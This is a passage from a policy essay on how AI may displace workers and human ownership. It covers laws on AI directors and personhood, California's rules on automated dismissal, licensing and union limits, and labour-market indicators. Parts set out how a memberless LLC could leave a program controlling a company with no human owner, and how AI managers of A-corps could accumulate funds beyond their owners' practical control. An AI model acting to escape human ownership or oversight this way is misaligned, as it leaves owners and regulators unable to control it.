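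Directors who decide nothing are an old problem. In 1999 an English court disqualified a nominee director on the Channel island of Sark who had held more than a thousand British directorships. Since the Caremark case of 1996, directors of Delaware companies have risked liability if they make no genuine attempt to monitor the company. But they owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so a conscientious human director of Ana's rival would still try to win Ana's clients.

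A business can also avoid the rule without leaving Delaware, because a limited liability company (LLC) needs no board and can have another company as its manager. Delaware's rule also wouldn't bind companies registered elsewhere, because American courts generally apply the law of the state of registration to a company's internal affairs. If one state allowed AI directors, companies from anywhere in the country could register there and use them. Some legal scholars already want AI to vote on boards alongside people.

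### Denying AI legal personhood

Legal personhood lets an entity own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* denies it to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. The ban dates from the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). In hearings on an earlier version, Representative Tammy Nichols talked about a tree that owns itself and an orangutan with legal personhood, so AI-run firms were probably not the main worry. Utah has a similar ban.

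Other state laws treat AI as its user's tool. In Arkansas, whoever gives a generative AI its instructions generally owns what it produces, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. In California, a company sued over harm from its AI can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). So a person or company owns whatever an AI earns and is to blame for what it does.

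An AI can still run a company. Idaho's ban expressly spares corporations and other business entities that the state already recognised. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how an LLC could end up with no people in it at all:

1. Someone sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. She signs an agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers money or other property to the company.
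4. She resigns as a member.

The company still owns the property and can make contracts, and only the program decides what the company does. In many states an LLC with no members dissolves after 90 days, but Bayern argued that the LLC's operating agreement could override this. Other lawyers doubt that a court would allow it. In a variant, two companies own each other, so each always has a member.

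Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that no government could close this route alone, because companies can easily move to places with looser laws and officials rarely know who controls the companies they register. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of Delaware, where someone registering an LLC has to name an agent who can receive legal papers, but not the owner. American states also usually recognise one another's companies, so Idaho would probably need another law to keep out a memberless company formed elsewhere.

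The loophole makes little difference to Ana, because a rival whose human owner reinvests every dollar and never reads a report competes just as hard as one with no owner. But the bans preserve the possibility that a human owner will change her mind and take the money out, and the government can tax her when she does.

### Limits on dismissal by AI

Personhood bans don't help an employee whose boss lets software decide whom to dismiss. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", addresses that case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, when an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, a person must corroborate the result. If the reviewer can't, or finds the result misleading, the employer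 may not use it. The employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them.

TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) stresses that a person can't merely approve the system's decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence a reviewer would need, such as evaluations, work samples and witness interviews.

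Enforcement is weaker, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If a proper review takes an hour of a $60-an-hour manager's time, an employer who considers only that penalty saves money by skipping the review whenever the chance of getting caught is below 12 per cent. California can also order remedies such as reinstatement, which makes skipping riskier. But legislators removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. They narrowed the bill from "workers" to "employees" and deleted its references to "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a driver off from a ride-hailing app. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that covered contractors and most employment decisions, including hiring and promotion.

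Europe has more experience with this kind of rule. Since 2018, EU law has generally given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Several drivers used it against Uber, which argued that its staff had reviewed their dismissals. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that the staff's role in most of these cases was little more than symbolic. Ben Green, who studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. California's demand for separate evidence is a sensible response to symbolic reviews, but it will work only if reviewers have time to look for the evidence.

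Even a perfect review wouldn't save Lena's wage, because an employer may still cut her job when AI does the work for $5. California has passed SB 951 for such cases, but it only requires employers to provide information. From January 2027, notices of mass layoffs caused by AI must list the jobs and tasks affected and the type of technology, under the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement." Ana's three-person firm is too small to be required to give this notice.

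### Professional licences and union contracts

Licensing laws reserve certain work for licensed people. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Illinois has barred AI from conducting therapy since August 2025, though therapists may use it for administrative work. Providers can't easily avoid these rules by moving, because the rules usually apply wherever the patient is. They don't help Ana, because anyone in the United States may keep a bakery's books without a licence.

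When the law requires a doctor to approve AI advice, the number of doctors needed depends on how long each case takes. Suppose a doctor who used to see three patients an hour now approves AI advice for 30. One doctor can then handle as many patients as ten did before, and the other nine will have no patients unless people seek far more care.

Licensing raises prices for patients and requires extra training from people who want to join the profession. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared American states with different licensing rules and estimated in 2023 that licensing destroys about 12 per cent of the value an occupation creates for workers and customers. Workers bore 70 per cent of that loss. The licences they studied kept out other people, so the loss may differ for licences that keep out AI.

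Unions can win similar limits by contract. Under the agreement that Hollywood writers reached in 2023, studios couldn't count AI as a writer or make writers use it. Dockworkers on the US east and Gulf coasts have a contract until 2030 that bars fully automated equipment. Both unions went on strike first, and the strikes hurt because employers couldn't replace the strikers. A strike would cost the employer much less if AI could already do the work, so a union has to win its terms before the technology is ready and again each time the contract expires. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. SB 947 also lets a union contract waive its rules if the contract offers specified protections instead.

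A 1937 agreement kept firemen on most American diesel locomotives, even though only steam engines needed them to feed the boiler. In 1963 an arbitration board let the railways phase out about 90 per cent of these jobs on freight and yard trains. The agreement had protected incomes for a generation, largely by paying people for work that had disappeared, while the railways were losing freight to lorries.

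### What past protection did to jobs and prices

France tried to protect small shopkeepers from supermarkets with the 1973 Royer law, which required anyone opening a large shop to get permission from a local board that included shopkeepers. Marianne Bertrand and Francis Kramarz (2002) compared regions whose boards approved more or fewer applications. Where boards were stricter, existing large retail chains became more dominant and employment grew more slowly. They estimated that retail employment could have been about 10 per cent higher without the law.

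In Italy, Fabiano Schivardi and Eliana Viviano (2011) found that tighter local limits on large shops were associated with higher profit margins, lower productivity and higher prices. In Britain, Raffaella Sadun (2015) found that planning rules against big out-of-town stores did not help the independent shops they were meant to protect, because the chains opened smaller branches in town centres, closer to the independents. India long reserved the manufacture of certain products for small firms. Leslie Martin, Shanthi Nataraj and Ann Harrison (2017) found that after the government lifted these restrictions, employment and wages grew faster in the districts most exposed to the change.

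The evidence on prices probably carries over to AI, because customers pay more when the law shields firms from a cheaper competitor. The evidence on jobs carries over less well. A French supermarket hires cashiers and shelf-stackers, so blocking it means fewer jobs, but an AI-run bookkeeping firm hires almost nobody. Blocking that firm might preserve jobs, at least until a bakery that pays more for bookkeeping raises the price of bread and its customers spend less elsewhere.

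A closer comparison is New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, which since 1949 has required a person to do something customers could do with a machine. Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek (2017) found that American self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump, so the ban does seem to keep some people in work. Estimates put its effect on price at a few cents a gallon. Oregon dropped a similar ban in 2023. New Jersey's has lasted partly because few drivers will cross a state line to fill up, whereas bookkeeping can move across borders far more easily.

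### Which rules hold

The table applies the three tests to the rules themselves. Its verdicts assume that some neighbouring state has no such rule.

| Rule | Does it survive the competition? | What does a person really decide? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human directors | Poorly, as firms can register elsewhere or become LLCs | As much or as little as the director chooses | Owners, very little |
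| No legal personhood for AI | Partly, as companies from other states can still trade | Whether to take money out of the firm | Hardly anyone |
| Human review of dismissals | Well for jobs that must stay in the state | Whether there are grounds to dismiss this employee | Employers |
| Professional licences | Well, as they apply where the customer is | Each case, if there is time | Customers and new entrants |
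| Union contracts | Well at a port, badly for work that can move | Whatever the union bargained for | Employers and their customers |

The cheapest rules do the least for people like Ana. Licences come closest to reserving paid work, but they also cost customers the most. To protect bookkeepers, a legislature would do best to apply the rule to sales, as with value-added tax, so that a firm anywhere would need a qualified person's check before selling to the bakery. It would also have to set a minimum time for each check, or the $2.40 would soon fall to 10 cents.

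State rules also face pressure from Washington. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold federal grants. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws from 29 states by 1 July, down from 121 laws from 39 states a year earlier. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI act with a narrower law on automated decisions about people. In late October, Congress was doing little while states continued to act, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. No court appears to have struck down the personhood bans or California's new workplace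 laws, though most of the California laws have yet to take effect.

### Bringing AI agents inside the law

Salib and Goldstein argue elsewhere that property rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace. *How to Count AIs*, which they wrote with Yonathan Arbel, takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the company's actions would have no legal effect without it. The manager could give limited powers to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $100.

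A national register would list each A-corp's owners and the keys needed to check its certificates. AI agents would have to register before doing significant business, and firms dealing with them would have to check that they had, much as banks verify their customers. A sale of an A-corp would take effect only once the register recorded it. Bayern's scenario, in which the owner disappears, would be much harder to arrange because every A-corp would need an identifiable human behind it. The closest existing laws are in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise organisations governed partly by software.

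Arbel, Salib and Goldstein answer the charge that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by pointing out that people would keep the vote, and that without A-corps the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and the tax might discourage work less among AIs than among people, because AIs may not value leisure. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record.

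This is a good answer about income, provided that voters still have the power to use those tools, but it is weaker on control. The proposal relies on competition to eliminate badly run A-corps, and the same competition favours owners who take little out. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein also expect that some owners would let their AIs spend part of the company's assets on goals of their own, as a kind of salary. Suppose an A-corp starts with $100 and earns 30 per cent a year. Each year the owner spends nine tenths of the profit on the original $100 and lets the AIs reinvest the other tenth, along with everything their fund earns. The fund grows larger than the original $100 in the tenth year. The owner still legally owns it, but taking it back might ruin a profitable arrangement.

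The register could help people even if A-corps did not. It could help a state tell whether a person or an AI made a deal, which the state must know to enforce a licence or a limit on AI contracts. Tax officials could also use it to see how much property AIs were managing. A government could require registration without letting AIs run companies on their own.

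## Reading the signs that people are being displaced

A government without such a register can still look for signs of displacement in payroll records, household surveys and company accounts. But nearly all of these signs could also have an ordinary cause, such as a recession, and some of the changes that would matter most to Ana don't appear in any official statistic.

### Labour's share of income

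If AI were reducing people's earnings relative to the rest of the economy, the labour share would fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But much of the decline happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before firms could buy work done by AI.

The labour share also moves with the business cycle. Profits usually drop faster than wages early in a recession, which pushes the share up, and it falls again as profits recover.

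Equipment that wears out quickly can also make labour's share of output misleading. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays workers 60 and spends 10 on replacing old equipment. It then buys AI chips that raise output to 110 and replacement costs to 20, while wages stay at 60. Labour's share of output falls from 60 to about 55 per cent. But the economy has 90 left after replacing equipment in both cases, and workers still get two thirds of it. The usual figures don't subtract replacement costs, so while firms are building data centres it is worth checking labour's share both with and without them.

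Wages may also be a late sign of displacement. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises pay for years before pay collapses. Hiring should fall sooner, because a firm can stop recruiting without laying anyone off, and beginners tend to do the routine work that is easiest to automate.

### Hiring of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on hiring. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

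Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment of this age group in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent.

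Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay hardly changed, experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. People aged 22 to 25 held only about 7 per cent of the jobs in 2022, and 57 per cent of those were in the two exposed groups, so the 11 per cent drop amounts to roughly half a per cent of all jobs in the sample.

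The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to take over tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, reported in October 2026 that the declines had deepened and that there were faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

The table shows how much faster employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI than in the most exposed fifth, and how the estimate changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare otherwise similar occupations. They don't claim that AI caused the gap. The table covers firms with continuous records since 2018.

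| What the comparison allows for | Gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

The 8-point gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Allowing for education makes the biggest difference, possibly because something else hurt jobs that need a degree. But AI may instead be replacing the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't need a degree, so education can't be the whole explanation.

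The payroll sample would probably have missed Ana. It contains few firms with under ten employees, and the main analysis covers only firms that stayed in the records throughout, so it would leave out both her closure and her rival's opening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the pattern holds when firms can enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may not represent new businesses well.

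*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before new jobs do. It follows US employment since 1978 and finds that each successive group of new firms adds jobs and keeps about 80 per cent of those it started with. If that pattern holds, early losses at established firms will look worse than the eventual result. The pattern may not hold if AI runs the new firms and they hire hardly anyone.

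### Remote work and other rival explanations

Remote work is the strongest rival explanation for the drop in hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and train people they rarely see, which makes beginners less attractive to hire. The occupations that people can do from home are also largely the ones that AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the rankings of occupations on these two measures, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

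Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure by itself, the junior share of new hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in highly exposed occupations than in occupations with low exposure. Remote work by itself gave a similar result. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero.

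A comparison of financial analysts, who can easily work from home, with construction carpenters, who can't, illustrates the size of the remote-work effect. Relative to carpenters, about five percent of new analyst hires have shifted from junior to senior workers. Firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

The timing is another reason to doubt that AI is behind the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

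When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap they had found shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Lambert and Schindler looked at the junior share of new hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in work up to June 2026. An effect that grew as AI improved would be harder to see in the earlier data. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

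Remote work and AI may also have combined to displace people. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks and put rote office work into a form machines could read. If so, there may be no clear way to tell which of the two is to blame.

Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) adds another possibility, that graduates who studied through the pandemic learned less and have weaker social skills. Later data could test this. If pandemic schooling were the cause, the problem would persist for these people into their late twenties but not affect graduates who come after them.

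Unemployment among recent graduates shows less sign of displacement. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly US household survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points without changing this conclusion.

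Graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in the three summer months than in the rest of the year, so anyone who compares July with March will mistake a seasonal rise for a crisis every summer.

Unemployment figures miss another kind of loss, because a graduate who gives up on accountancy and works in a bar counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed and 42 per cent were underemployed, meaning they had jobs that don't usually need a degree. Young people could therefore be losing jobs exposed to AI without becoming unemployed. But underemployment also has other causes, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, which suggests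 a general slowdown.

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI seems to have fallen, at least in the firms that ADP serves. AI may well account for some of the drop, but nobody has shown how much.

### Firms that need fewer people

If market selection favoured AI-run firms, revenue per employee would rise and more firms would operate without staff. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání* reports that, according to the payments company Stripe, the number of one-person firms with more than $1 million in annual revenue doubled in two years, and the number with more than $10 million almost tripled. It also cites a Harvard Business School study of 50,000 start-ups, in which those focused on AI had about a quarter fewer staff than the others.

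These figures are only a hint. A one-person firm still has a person in charge, and that person may pay contractors who aren't on the payroll. Stripe's count can also grow because more firms use Stripe or because inflation pushes more of them past $1 million. Low costs aren't guaranteed either. CzechCrunch describes Ben Broca, whose company sells AI tools that run small firms. It won 10,000 paying customers in a few months, but Broca lost money on many accounts until he switched to free Chinese models.

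Revenue can also understate how much work has moved to AI. Suppose a town buys 1,000 hours of bookkeeping a month at $60 an hour, and AI-run firms then take half of those hours at $5 an hour. The human-run firms now earn $30,000 and the AI-run firms $2,500, so the AI-run firms do half of the work but have less than 8 per cent of the revenue. Revenue per employee could overstate the shift, because it would rise if a firm dismissed its bookkeepers and hired an outside agency, even if no AI were involved. Statisticians would therefore need to count customers or hours of work as well.

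The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows AI use spreading, but long-run comparisons are unreliable because the Bureau changed the question in November 2025, from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* gives the earliest figure, 3.7 per cent of firms in September 2023. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months with the question unchanged. This is a real increase, but the survey counts a bakery that drafts its emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that lets AI set its prices.

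*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) finds that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings has stayed at 37 per cent.

Company earnings can stay flat even when AI changes a lot. Suppose every accountancy firm saves $10 an hour with AI, and competition makes them all cut their hourly prices by the same amount. Their clerks lose work and their clients pay less, but no firm earns more. The McKinsey figure also covers only whether managers see any effect, not how large it is.

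Research on programmers suggests that AI's output often stalls before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Human review and testing may still be limiting the pace, or users may not want much more software. Counting lines of code would therefore greatly exaggerate how far AI has replaced people in making products that customers use. The tests of AI-run shops also show that people still do much of the work around the AI.

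### Bargaining and ownership

Nobody publishes a regular measure of how much people lose by using a weaker agent. In Anthropic's office market, the gap between weaker and stronger agents was about an eighth of the average price, but this was a single experiment among colleagues. An unadjusted comparison of what real customers pay would be misleading, because people with better agents are probably richer and buy different things.

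A regulator could instead send two agents to buy the same goods with the same instructions. If prices average $20 and typically vary by $10, the usual rule of thumb for detecting a gap of $2.50 is

purchases per agent = 16 × (10/2.50)^2

or 256. This gives an 80 per cent chance of finding the gap if it exists. It would be cheap to repeat every few months. But if sellers' agents became so good that they beat every buyer's agent equally, the gap between buyers would be zero while all of them paid more. The regulator would also have to track sellers' profit margins.

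Ownership is harder to measure. Official statistics would show people and their institutions owning all capital even if many companies no longer answered to their owners. The portion of profits that reaches people as dividends and share buybacks would be more informative, but it would fall during a data-centre boom even if owners were in full control and expected to collect the money later. Rising share prices could also make people look secure on average when most of them own very little stock. The most useful addition would be a count of companies with no identifiable human owner, but most countries lack the records to produce it.

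### Setting thresholds

A measure is more useful to a government that has decided in advance what reading should prompt action. *Silicon Boundaries*, a joint programme of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and the research organisation Theia Finance Labs, is one attempt to set such thresholds. A boundary here is the point at which AI and related technologies start to do society more harm than good by making it unstable. The idea comes from the planetary boundaries of environmental science, which mark limits such as the amount of carbon dioxide the climate can safely absorb.

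The first version of the framework has 45 boundaries in nine categories. *Silicon Boundaries*, the report by Thomä and Caldecott that launched the idea in March 2026, includes a category called "economic participation and distributional stability". It covers lost jobs and skills, markets that a few winners dominate, algorithms that set wages, barriers to getting ahead, and inequality between those who adopt AI and those who don't. Lena's lost offers would count under this category, though they can't under the theories of personal boundaries.

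Thomä and Caldecott were still preparing definitions and thresholds when they published the report, so there was no set number of lost offers that counted as too many. The programme expects thresholds to differ between societies and to move as laws and training improve. One of the few numbers they give is ambiguous. They write that in a pessimistic scenario AI could increase unemployment rates by 5 to 10 per cent, which could mean per cent or percentage points. The OPB report put unemployment among all US workers at 4.1 per cent. A 10 per cent rise would bring that rate to 4.5 per cent, while a rise of 10 percentage points would bring it to 14.1 per cent.

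A government that sets a threshold for action also has to choose which version of the measure to use. Suppose it had promised to act once young workers in the most exposed jobs fell 15 points behind those in the least exposed. The raw gap, 17.9 points, has already passed that threshold, but the gap is only 8 points after adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work. Waiting for a clear drop in pay would avoid false alarms, but in Korinek and Suh's model the government would then act only after most tasks had been automated.

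So far, a government could set a trigger for only some of the routes. Hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs and the number of very small firms with high revenue are both changing, though AI's part in either change is uncertain. The labour share is at a record low after a decline that began well before AI. Total employment, base pay and graduates' unemployment don't show widespread displacement, and the share of firms reporting an effect of AI on earnings hasn't risen. No regular figures exist for bargaining between unequal agents or for human control of capital, so losses there could grow for years before anyone noticed.
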